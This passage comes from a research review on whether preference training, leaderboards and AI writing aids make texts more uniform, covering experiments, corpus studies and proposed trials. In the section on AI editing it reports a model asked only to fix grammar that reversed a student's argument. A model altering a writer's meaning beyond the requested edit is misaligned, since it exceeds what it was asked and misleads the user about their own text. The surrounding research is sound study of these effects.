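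Instruct's sources included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already tuned to people's preferences. If voters' tastes shaped those models, Olmo could have learned the same tastes during instruction tuning, before its own preference optimization began. Anyone comparing the stages would then wrongly attribute to instruction tuning a habit that started with preferences. The same could happen in pretraining, since the web now contains a lot of text by AI assistants.

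Preferences influenced even Fortier and colleagues' experiment. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, wrote the metaphors they used to train their model, and they used a reward model to choose which saved version to test. Neither choice explains why the model favored river metaphors, because none of the 30 original metaphors was about time. But it is hard to find an instruction-tuned model that earlier preference training hasn't influenced.

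Developers can also narrow a model by selecting among its answers. In computer simulations, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeatedly fitted a simple statistical model to its own output, keeping only the samples closest to what a checker favored. With 100 or 300 samples per round, a minority group in the data disappeared if the new samples replaced the old ones, but only shrank if the old data was kept. The simulations used simple distributions rather than texts, but many developers do use a reward model or an AI judge to choose which generated answers become training data. Releasing whichever finished version Arena's voters like best could have a similar effect, and comparing training stages would not detect it.

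### The experiment that would isolate the votes

None of these studies measures how leaderboard votes in particular affect the variety of answers. Olmo's preference data, for example, came from a method called delta learning and from GPT's judgments rather than from a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a model trained on Arena data, but reports how often it won, not how much its answers varied. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers have changed preference optimization to increase variety by making it one of the goals. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work.

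A direct test would start with one pretrained model and instruction examples that people had written without AI. After instruction tuning, the researchers would make three copies:

1. The first gets no further training.
2. The second trains on leaderboard votes.
3. The third trains on equally many pairs of answers to the same requests, with deliberately varied preferences. Where two answers are about equally good, the label favors the less common idea or style.

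The second and third copies need the same training method, $\beta$ and number of steps, because a model that trains longer or under a weaker penalty can move further from its starting point. The researchers would then give each copy new requests, collect many answers, measure how much the answers vary in content and form, and have people rate their quality. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, since chance can make two runs differ.

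If the second copy's answers are narrower than the third's, the votes themselves reduce variety. If both copies are equally narrow but the first is more varied, the cause is more likely to be the training method. If all three are equally narrow, the researchers should look at pretraining or the instruction data. The third copy might be more varied only because it writes worse, so the researchers would have to compare answers of similar quality.

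To test whether training on votes also makes different models write alike, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a pretrained model from another developer. If the claim about leaderboards is right, the two copies trained on votes should write more like each other than the two trained on varied preferences.

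## Test whether writing with AI makes texts more alike

Similar models need not make their users write alike, so researchers have to compare the texts that people actually produce. The best way is a randomized experiment:

1. Assign writers at random to work with or without AI. If they chose for themselves, those who picked AI might already write more alike, perhaps because they had less to say.
2. Give both groups the same topics and limits on time and length.
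3. Compare each text with the others that the same group wrote on the same topic, and average the similarities.
4. Compare the averages. The group without AI provides the human baseline.
5. Have readers rate the texts without telling them who used AI.

Twenty-four writers form 276 pairs, and each writer belongs to 23 of them, so one writer with an unusual style lowers 23 similarity scores. A statistical test that treats the 276 pairs as independent will therefore find significant differences too often. A safer method is to shuffle the labels "AI" and "no AI" among the writers thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

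### Better stories, narrower collection

AI can improve every text and still reduce the variety of the whole set. Suppose four people write a story about the sea, first alone and then with ideas from the same model, and readers rate each story out of ten:

| Writer | Alone | With AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| First | A storm, rated 4 | A treasure map, rated 7 |
| Second | A mutiny, rated 5 | A treasure map, rated 7 |
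| Third | A stowaway, rated 6 | A treasure map, rated 7 |
| Fourth | A whale, rated 7 | A whale, rated 7 |

The average rating rises from 5.5 to 7, and nobody's story gets worse. But only three of the six pairs of stories now have different plots, down from all six. Someone who reads one story at a time would notice only the improvement. The first writer could restore some variety by going back to the storm, but would lose three points.

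Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found much the same pattern in a real experiment. They asked 293 people in the UK, not selected for writing skill, to each write an eight-sentence adventure story set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers had no AI. Another third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

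Readers rated stories 5.4% higher for novelty when writers could get one idea from an AI, and 8.1% higher when they could get five, than stories by people working alone. They also found the stories written with access to AI ideas more enjoyable. The writers who gained most had scored lowest on a short creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. The highest scorers, like the fourth writer in the table, gained little or nothing.

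The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, a story's closeness to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. Among people working alone, the least and most typical stories were 8.1 points apart, so the typical story moved towards the center by about a tenth of that distance (10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with up to five).

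The writers couldn't paste the ideas into their stories or write their own prompts, so reading a three-sentence summary was enough to make their stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer has a reason to use AI, but the stories become less varied when they all do. However, they didn't pay anyone to be original, and people who could write their own prompts might rely on the model more or steer it towards something unusual.

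### A base model and a tuned model as writing aids

Comparing writing with AI to writing without it can't identify which property of the AI matters. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, also compared two models, which helps identify it. One was GPT-3, a pretrained model, and the other was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. They hired 38 experienced writers and editors to write opinion essays of around 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT. They randomized the topics and the order, and collected 100 essays of each kind.

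The writers could press a key to see five suggested continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all. They used the two models about equally, accepting suggestions roughly 70% of the time with either. Text from the model made up 36% of the final essays written with GPT-3 and 32% of those written with InstructGPT.

To compare the arguments, Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then measured how much the wording of each list overlapped with those for other essays on the same topic, and how many of the key points in each set were distinct:

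| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The share of distinct points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but texts written with InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four cutoffs tested. The overlap was 8% higher with InstructGPT than without AI, a statistically significant increase. With GPT-3 it was 3% higher, which could be chance. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 had no effect, but the difference between the two models was also statistically significant.

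The extra repetition came from the model's sentences. The sentences people wrote themselves repeated phrases no more often than those in essays written without AI. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's.

This contrast bears directly on whether training towards preferences matters. Both groups of essays had similar amounts of AI help through the same interface, so suggestions alone can't explain the difference. Something about the tuned model made people's essays more alike. This is the only result here that links a model's training to diversity between writers, since the studies of training stages measured only the models' own answers.

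The comparison between the two models doesn't isolate preference optimization, because InstructGPT had also learned from example requests and answers. OpenAI offered the models as separate products, so they may have differed in other ways too. OpenAI released this version of InstructGPT in late 2022, before Arena existed, so a developer's own feedback data can narrow what people write without any public leaderboard. Removing the leaderboard therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the effect.

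### Whose style people move towards

If writers converge, some may move further than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) randomly chose some of their 60 Indian and 58 American participants to receive autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

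An Indian essay and an American essay on the same topic had an average embedding similarity of 0.48 when written without AI and 0.54 when written with it. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair written with AI would be more alike than a random pair written without it about 62% of the time. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less, with a *d* of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans.

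Agarwal and colleagues compared essays when only one nationality had AI to see which group's writing moved more toward the other's. When only the Indians had it, their essays moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted ones. When only the Americans had it, their essays moved about half as far toward the Indians' (0.12 standard deviations). The Indians also took more of their text from the AI's suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), so some of the difference may come from how much they used the tool.

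The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions. Five of 36 Indians who used AI wrote about Christmas, nearly the same proportion as the three of 24 who didn't use it. The changes were clearer in how people described Indian subjects. One unassisted essay on Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one described family gatherings, new clothes and gifts.

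The leave request is a useful check because it didn't ask for anything specific to a culture. A simple classifier guessed each writer's country from the email's embedding. It was correct for 83% of the emails written without AI but only 60% of those written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored nearly as well on the emails written with AI, since 55% of their writers were Indian. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell no more for Indians than for Americans.

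The direction of these results is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Agarwal and colleagues' significance tests suggest, because they treated thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent. Their study also shows that a wider vocabulary can hide growing similarity between essays. With AI, Indian writers used a wider range of words in each essay, matching the Americans, but the essays as a set became more alike.

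### Who writes the draft

How much variety people lose depends on how much of the writing they hand over to AI. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that argumentative essays and stories both varied less when AI wrote the draft than when people wrote alone or led the writing with AI's help.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini and let them decide how much to use it. Twelve of the 55 chose not to use it for the essay. The researchers sorted the 55 into 28 light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 heavy users.

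The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

The comparison isn't randomized, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. A fairer comparison would include all 55 people who had access. If the light users took a neutral position as often as people without AI, the increase for the whole group would be about 34%, half the headline figure.

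Comparing light users with the group without AI could also help to rule out self-selection. Random assignment should give the groups with and without AI about the same share of undecided people at the start. If heavy use merely attracted those people, the remaining light users should be more opinionated than the group without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues report that light users' essays were spread out much like the unassisted ones on a map of their embeddings, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster. But the map reflects everything else in an essay as well as its stance, so it can't settle the question.

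Rewards also matter. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) randomized both access to AI and what people could earn a bonus for. In the first study, 200 people wrote short stories. In the second, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and the other half for technical quality. People with AI could chat freely with GPT-5 mini but had to use it at least once.

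Most of them asked for a complete draft at some point, including 91% of the story writers. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted them unchanged. After they had edited and asked for revisions, their texts varied nearly as much as those by people working alone, though on most embedding measures they still varied less. An experiment that only collects chatbots' drafts would therefore exaggerate the effect on human writing.

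Among people with access to AI, those offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger study. The originality group kept using the model but copied less of its text. Raghavan's earlier theory of competition predicts a change in this direction, since similarity now cost writers money. The group's texts were also somewhat lower in technical quality, but Jo and Raghavan compared texts of similar quality and concluded that weaker writing alone couldn't explain the added variety.

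Only the most original texts won the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition itself may have contributed. Even with the originality bonus, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people writing alone. Participants who knew AI tools better relied more on the suggestions and wrote more uniform texts.

### When AI only edits

Many people write their own text and ask a model only to correct it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested the effects of this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays after receiving expert comments, so their second drafts show how people revise without AI. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five kinds of request, from fixing the grammar to expanding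 the essay.

The students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when asked only to fix the grammar. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, kept that conclusion but changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, so the argument no longer made sense.

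The test was harder than an ordinary grammar check because the expert comments also covered claims and evidence, so a model that received them might reasonably have changed more than grammar. But the comments can't fully explain the changes, because the models shifted the essays' emotional tone even more when they edited without comments.

A shift in a shared direction also doesn't prove that texts have become more alike. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction on a map, the gaps between them would stay the same. The gaps shrink only if the essays move towards a common point. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited essays as less diverse, but the large shared shift is mainly evidence that the models change what people meant. Since no writer could reject the edits, the experiment doesn't show how many they would have accepted.

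*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, November 2026) examines what readers lose when messages become more uniform. In the study, four small open models polished messages that people had already rated for qualities such as rudeness, hostility and distress. One commenter predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". The polished version said only that another incident was a matter of time.

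Chen and Chen trained programs to estimate the human ratings from the text, then measured how well the estimates ranked the messages before and after polishing. Meta's Llama 3.1 replaced 36% of the original words and word pieces, and the programs' accuracy in ranking hostility fell to 42% of its original level. Their accuracy fell to 67% for politeness but hardly changed for irony and topic. Across all the models and requests, the hostility signal fell by about 9.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of the text that was changed.

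Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of social signals. When the researchers translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the text changed, but at least 89% of every social signal survived. Training a program on polished messages restored only 39% of its lost ability to detect hostility, which suggests that polishing had removed much of the information. If half the senders used Llama to polish their messages, a program looking for the most hostile tenth of senders would find 73% of the hostile senders who hadn't used it and 6% of those who had.

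Senders often want to sound more polite, so a loss of variety isn't always harmful. But a moderator, or a friend trying to judge how upset someone is, may need those differences in tone. The results depended heavily on the model. Given the same request, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the text and preserved at least 94% of every social signal. As in the essay revisions, nobody decided whether to send the polished version, so these results describe the models' edits rather than people's final messages.

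### The average effect and whether it lasts

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies in a meta-analysis, using a method that accounts for several results coming from the same study. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant average effect of *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people using AI would be higher than one from people without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result held up in checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings.

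The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis sorted tasks into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art, and found no strong evidence that the effect differed among the groups other than idea generation. The average therefore covers more than prose, and the effect could be larger for a business proposal than for a poem.

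In some cases, the experiments above found little or no measurable loss of diversity between writers, such as in essays written with GPT-3 and those by light users of GPT-4o mini. None found a clear gain from AI. The small average loss probably combines conditions in which writers barely converge with others in which they converge a lot.

There is less evidence on whether people keep writing alike after they stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that the effect persists in a subset of studies that gave people new creative tasks afterwards, but Dolan notes that this subset was small. Lee's Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026) describes a seven-day experiment from a study of what its researchers call a "creative scar". People's creativity scores dropped when they lost access to AI, but their work became even more alike over the following months.

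Padmakumar and He found no such carry-over in the sentences that people wrote themselves. Both findings could be true, because Padmakumar and He's writers averaged fewer than three essays with each model, at about 15 minutes per essay, and a habit could take longer to form. A good test of whether the effect lasts would have both groups write without AI weeks later, on new topics, since people might remember the model's ideas about the old ones.

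### A trial that would test the leaderboard's effect

Nearly all these experiments compare AI with no AI. They support the third link in the chain, that people who use models write more alike, but not the claim that leaderboards are to blame. Padmakumar and He compared two models, but neither had trained on leaderboard votes. To test the claim, researchers could give writers the four preference-trained models from the proposed experiment on training stages, which include one trained on votes and one trained on varied preferences from each of two developers:

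1. Randomly assign writers to one of the four models or to no AI. Use the same interface for every model and hide its name.
2. Ask for several kinds of text, such as a letter, a story and an opinion essay, and let people prompt and edit freely.
3. Measure how alike the texts are among people who used the same model, and between people who used different developers' models with the same kind of preference training.
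4. Have readers rate the quality without knowing which model, if any, the writer used.
5. Several weeks later, have everyone write on new topics without AI.

The most important comparison is between people who used different developers' models. If the claim about leaderboards is right, people using the two vote-trained models should write more like each other than people using the other two. If texts are equally alike under both kinds of training, and more alike than those from the group without AI, then AI assistance reduces variety but the leaderboard's votes aren't the reason.

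Human readers are needed to rate quality. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that AI judges in a similar experiment disagreed with each other and consistently favored AI-written text. If the vote-trained models wrote in a style that AI judges favor, the judges could mistake that style for quality.

The trial would also have to be large. With one independent score per writer, it would need about 140 writers per group to detect an effect of 0.334 standard deviations four times out of five. The difference between two tuned models is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. If it were half as large, each group would need about 560 writers. The largest groups in Doshi and Hauser's and Jo and Raghavan's experiments had 100.

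## Check whether people's own language is changing

Randomized trials measure how AI affects texts while people have access to it. The claim is also that the effect lasts and spreads, so people's language should grow more uniform even when they aren't using a model. Researchers look for this by comparing large collections of texts from before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

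Such a collection can change in three ways:

1. AI writes some of the texts.
2. People write the texts and AI edits them.
3. People change their own habits, and write or speak differently without any help.

If every AI tool disappeared tomorrow, the only effect left would be the change in people's own language habits. Trott likewise separates a change in people's "internal sense of language" from an increase in the AI text they come across.

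AI-written text can make a collection more uniform while every person writes exactly as before. Suppose people's posts on a forum average 18 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 6. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 36. Then automated accounts arrive and write a third of all posts. These also average 18 words per sentence, but their standard deviation is only 3, so their variance is 9. The variance of the whole forum falls by a quarter:

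$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 36 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 9 = 27$$

The opposite can also happen. If the automated posts average 27 words per sentence, the gap of 9 between the two averages adds $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 9^2 = 18$, and the variance rises to 45. The forum then looks more varied, even though the automated posts vary little and people write as they did before. To detect a change in people's own writing habits, researchers have to follow the same people over time or study settings where AI can't supply the words.

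### How much of the web involves AI

The best recent estimate of how much online text involves AI comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which applied an AI detector to 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026). The overall figure is lower partly because it includes older pages that are still online.

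Results from before ChatGPT give an idea of how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. Pew Research Center reports that it flagged 1.1% of .com pages in early 2021. Most of those were probably false alarms, since few people used AI to write then. By early 2026 it flagged 9.4%. If it still wrongly flags 1.1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the true share is about 8.4%. The flagged share of .gov pages rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

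Pew Research Center also found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on the web since 2023. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) quotes its finding that phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Suppose that AI pages make up 10% of the web and that human pages haven't changed. AI pages would then have to contain em dashes about 11 times as often as human pages to double the overall frequency, and the "not just" phrase about 21 times as often to triple it. If the real ratios are lower, the detector has missed a lot of AI text, the mix of websites has changed, or people have started writing this way too, but we can't tell which from the totals.

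AI text also hasn't spread evenly. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. Neither of its two detectors showed a larger rise in machine-like comments in communities where people seek information than in comparison communities.

### A fall in variety after ChatGPT

In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of whether writing has become more uniform, with the same lead author as the opinion article on homogenization. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies based on seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. One of the first study's two parts tracks published writing month by month from January 2018. It covers 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and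 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers.

For each text, the researchers calculated five measures of complexity. Four describe vocabulary, such as the share of words that are distinct, and the other is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much each measure varied between the texts of a given month and averaged the five variances. To test for a break, they fitted this model:

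$$\text{variance in month } m = a + b \cdot \text{Time}_m + c \cdot \text{Onset}_m + d \cdot \text{Post}_m$$

Time counts the months from the beginning. Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, so $c$ measures a sudden jump or drop. Post counts the months since the release, so $d$ measures how much the slope changed. Together, $c$ and $d$ measure how the months after the release differ from what the earlier trend would predict.

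| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Change in slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Downward |
| Patch articles | Rising | Drop | Downward, barely significant |
| Paper abstracts | Falling | None detected | Further downward |

Variety therefore declined in all three collections after the release, relative to the earlier trend. Only Patch had a sudden drop, and abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT existed. Texts became more complex on average, and their complexity varied less. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, wrongly says that AI use reduced complexity.

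Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate the share of AI texts each month, and tested whether adding past shares predicted the variance better than its own history alone. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch, the only site with a sudden drop. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used data from up to 20 months earlier, and the data end only 24 months after the release.

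Even a solid prediction wouldn't show that people's own writing had changed. The variance covers all the texts, including those the detector flagged, so the decline could come entirely from AI-written stories and abstracts, as in the forum example.

### What else can cause a break

In this design, anything else that changed around the end of 2022 can look like an effect of ChatGPT, and so can the end of an earlier trend. For example, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) retracts Liu's own finding that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT.

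Conservatives' comments in one forum shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Liu's original measure gave shorter comments lower similarity scores, so the early years looked like a trend towards variety. The model extended that trend past 2022, but similarity stopped falling when comments stopped getting shorter. The model therefore counted the gap between its forecast and the actual scores as a sudden rise in uniformity.

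Liu then compared comments only with others of similar length, using all 6,056,593 comments from the two political forums in the original study. The conservatives' shift at ChatGPT's release shrank to 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48. Liu also tested more than two thousand other dates as the break, and about a third produced a larger upward shift. The result still depends on the starting year. When Liu began the series in 2021 instead of 2019, similarity rose at the release among both conservatives and progressives in the conservative forum.

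The most relevant test in the reanalysis follows individual authors. If AI had made people's writing more alike, each author's comments should have moved closer to the average for the rest of their group. Instead, the comments moved slightly away in three of the four groups and showed no clear change in the fourth. Conservatives' and progressives' comments did grow more alike in both forums, but that happened between 2019 and 2022.

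Liu also gives a reason to doubt the decline in Sourati and colleagues' collections. One of their five measures is word entropy, which is higher when a text's words are harder to predict. On the political forums Liu studied, the spread of word entropy fell after 2022, but it closely tracked the spread of comment lengths, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. After Liu removed the effect of length, the spread of word entropy hadn't changed. Sourati and colleagues didn't adjust for length in their calculation. The decline they found might remain after this adjustment, since they studied other kinds of writing, but the effect of length is the first thing to check.

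Similarity scores can mislead when texts get longer, just as they can when texts get shorter. Liu and Shu analyzed 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two technical sites, similarity measured with one embedding model rose sharply after November 2022, but it rose even more for random answers of the same lengths. The real answers had grown by an average of 6 words on one site and 15 on the other, perhaps because of AI, but the added length doesn't show whether their ideas had become more alike.

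News and new members can also affect the measurements. Comments from different Reddit discussions became more similar in the week of a major political event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. New members can change a forum's overall style even if no individual member's writing changes. In the conservative forum, people who had first commented there after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of the later comments.

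A longer history makes it easier to recognize a trend that started too early for AI to have caused it. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. Words grew longer and the prose became harder to read, but the trend shifted in the early 2020s, no later than the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing change.

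They also conclude that CHI prose did not become more uniform. The papers' vocabulary grew more varied, but that is weak evidence, since each paper can use more distinct words even if they all use the same ones. They tested uniformity directly by measuring how much phrasing different papers shared. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back to its historical level by 2026. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which could have changed how people wrote.

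### What a rewrite removes

To isolate what AI does to a text, Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They report statistically significant falls of 21% to 50% in the variance of complexity. Measured by standard deviation, a typical text ended up 11% to 29% closer to the average.

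The effect depends a lot on the model and the task. For two of the requests, rephrasing and fixing grammar, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, request and type of text, by about 16% to 51%. It rose by 23% when Meta's Llama 3 fixed the grammar of abstracts.

The rewrites kept most of the content. The embedding similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four team members rated nearly all of the 20 pairs they compared "very similar". These checks could easily miss a small change that matters, such as the reversed argument about self-driving cars in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment.

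The second study asked whether rewriting hides who wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess authors' traits from speeches in the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news stories. They then gave the programs rewritten versions of the texts. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last column is calculated from the others:

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
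|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The errors leaned in particular directions, with the programs more often mistaking Republicans for Democrats and younger people for older ones after the texts were rewritten. But the programs had been trained only on original texts, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewrites. Training new programs on the rewrites would show how much information about the writers the rewriting had removed.

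In the third study, the researchers checked known links between word choice and traits. Some nearly disappeared, such as women's greater use of negative emotion words. Others hardly changed but were still listed as lost because they were no longer statistically significant. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Both correlations are tiny, so the programs' errors are better evidence that rewriting hides writers' traits.

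As in the earlier editing experiments, nobody reviewed the models' changes. The results make it plausible that AI editing contributed to the decline seen in published texts, but they can't show whether anyone's unassisted writing has changed.

### Shared wording, different solutions

People may let AI choose the wording while keeping the main decisions for themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) makes this argument using computer code, where wording and main decisions are easier to separate than in prose. The study covers 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where participants compete to make the best predictions from data.

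Many of these programs contain a "random seed", a number that lets others reproduce their results. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 42% of the programs with a seed used 42 as the seed. By May 2026, 92% did. The chance that two randomly chosen programs with a seed both used 42 rose from about 18% to 84%.

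The rest of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and routine steps such as loading data, but Burtch found no such change in the methods people used to solve the problem. The pattern also held among contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so newcomers can't explain it. Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the model which method to use but don't mention the seed, so the model fills in its usual choice.

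The evidence that methods stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The estimated trend for methods was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval includes a decline in variety as steep as the one for wording. Contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar methods. Kaggle competitors are also rewarded for finding a better solution than their rivals, an incentive people don't have when they write a condolence letter.

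Burtch's results also seem to contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding that different models say similar things in different words. Both could be true if the effect depends on whether the person or the model makes each choice. Qiu and colleagues left the ideas to the models, while Kaggle contestants often bring their own. By the same logic, someone who asks a chatbot for "a wedding toast" would leave both the ideas and the words to the model, while someone who supplies three stories about the couple would contribute more of the ideas.

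### When a word spreads

Counting words that AI favors is a popular way to trace its influence. For each language in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave a GPT model the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 news articles, then compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. Words with a similar meaning were among those the model favored most in 24 of the 34 languages.

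Juzek then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in the news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The average change was +15.1%, compared with −4.5% for words that the model and journalists used equally often. The overused words became 25.5% more common in English and 70.8% more common in German, but 29.9% less common in Japanese.

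The news collection consists of shuffled sentences without authors or outlets, so nobody can tell whether the same journalists changed their wording or the mix of websites changed. In ten languages with data back to 2012, many of the words Juzek tracked were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT, and their use rose faster afterwards. Models also overuse different words. GPT's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only at 0.46 with Gemini's, so people who use different chatbots may pick up different words.

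A word can become more common without making writing less diverse. Suppose 90% of writers use "stress" and 10% use "emphasize" for the same idea. Two writers picked at random would choose different words 18% of the time. If "emphasize" grows to 50%, they would differ 50% of the time, so writing has become more varied. Variety falls only after "emphasize" passes 50%, and it returns to 18% when the word reaches 90%. The seed 42 did become that dominant, but words such as "delve" are still rare. Juzek says the results don't mean languages are becoming more alike overall.

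### Evidence from speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* because people can't paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. Their data now run to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, then used a program trained on human ratings to remove speech that sounded scripted, leaving 824,634 episodes. The program is right about 90% of the time, so some scripted speech probably remains.

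They used a synthetic control to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The control was a weighted average of other words that GPT models neither favor nor avoid, and it had closely followed "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above this estimate, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. It was about 30% above in education and business podcasts, 9% above in a sample from all categories, and 7% below in sports.

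The pattern went beyond one word. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common. The evidence was clear for 13 of the increases and two of the decreases. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier dates and found no similar rise before ChatGPT. Words that the models avoided did not become rarer, so speakers seem to have added new words without dropping others.

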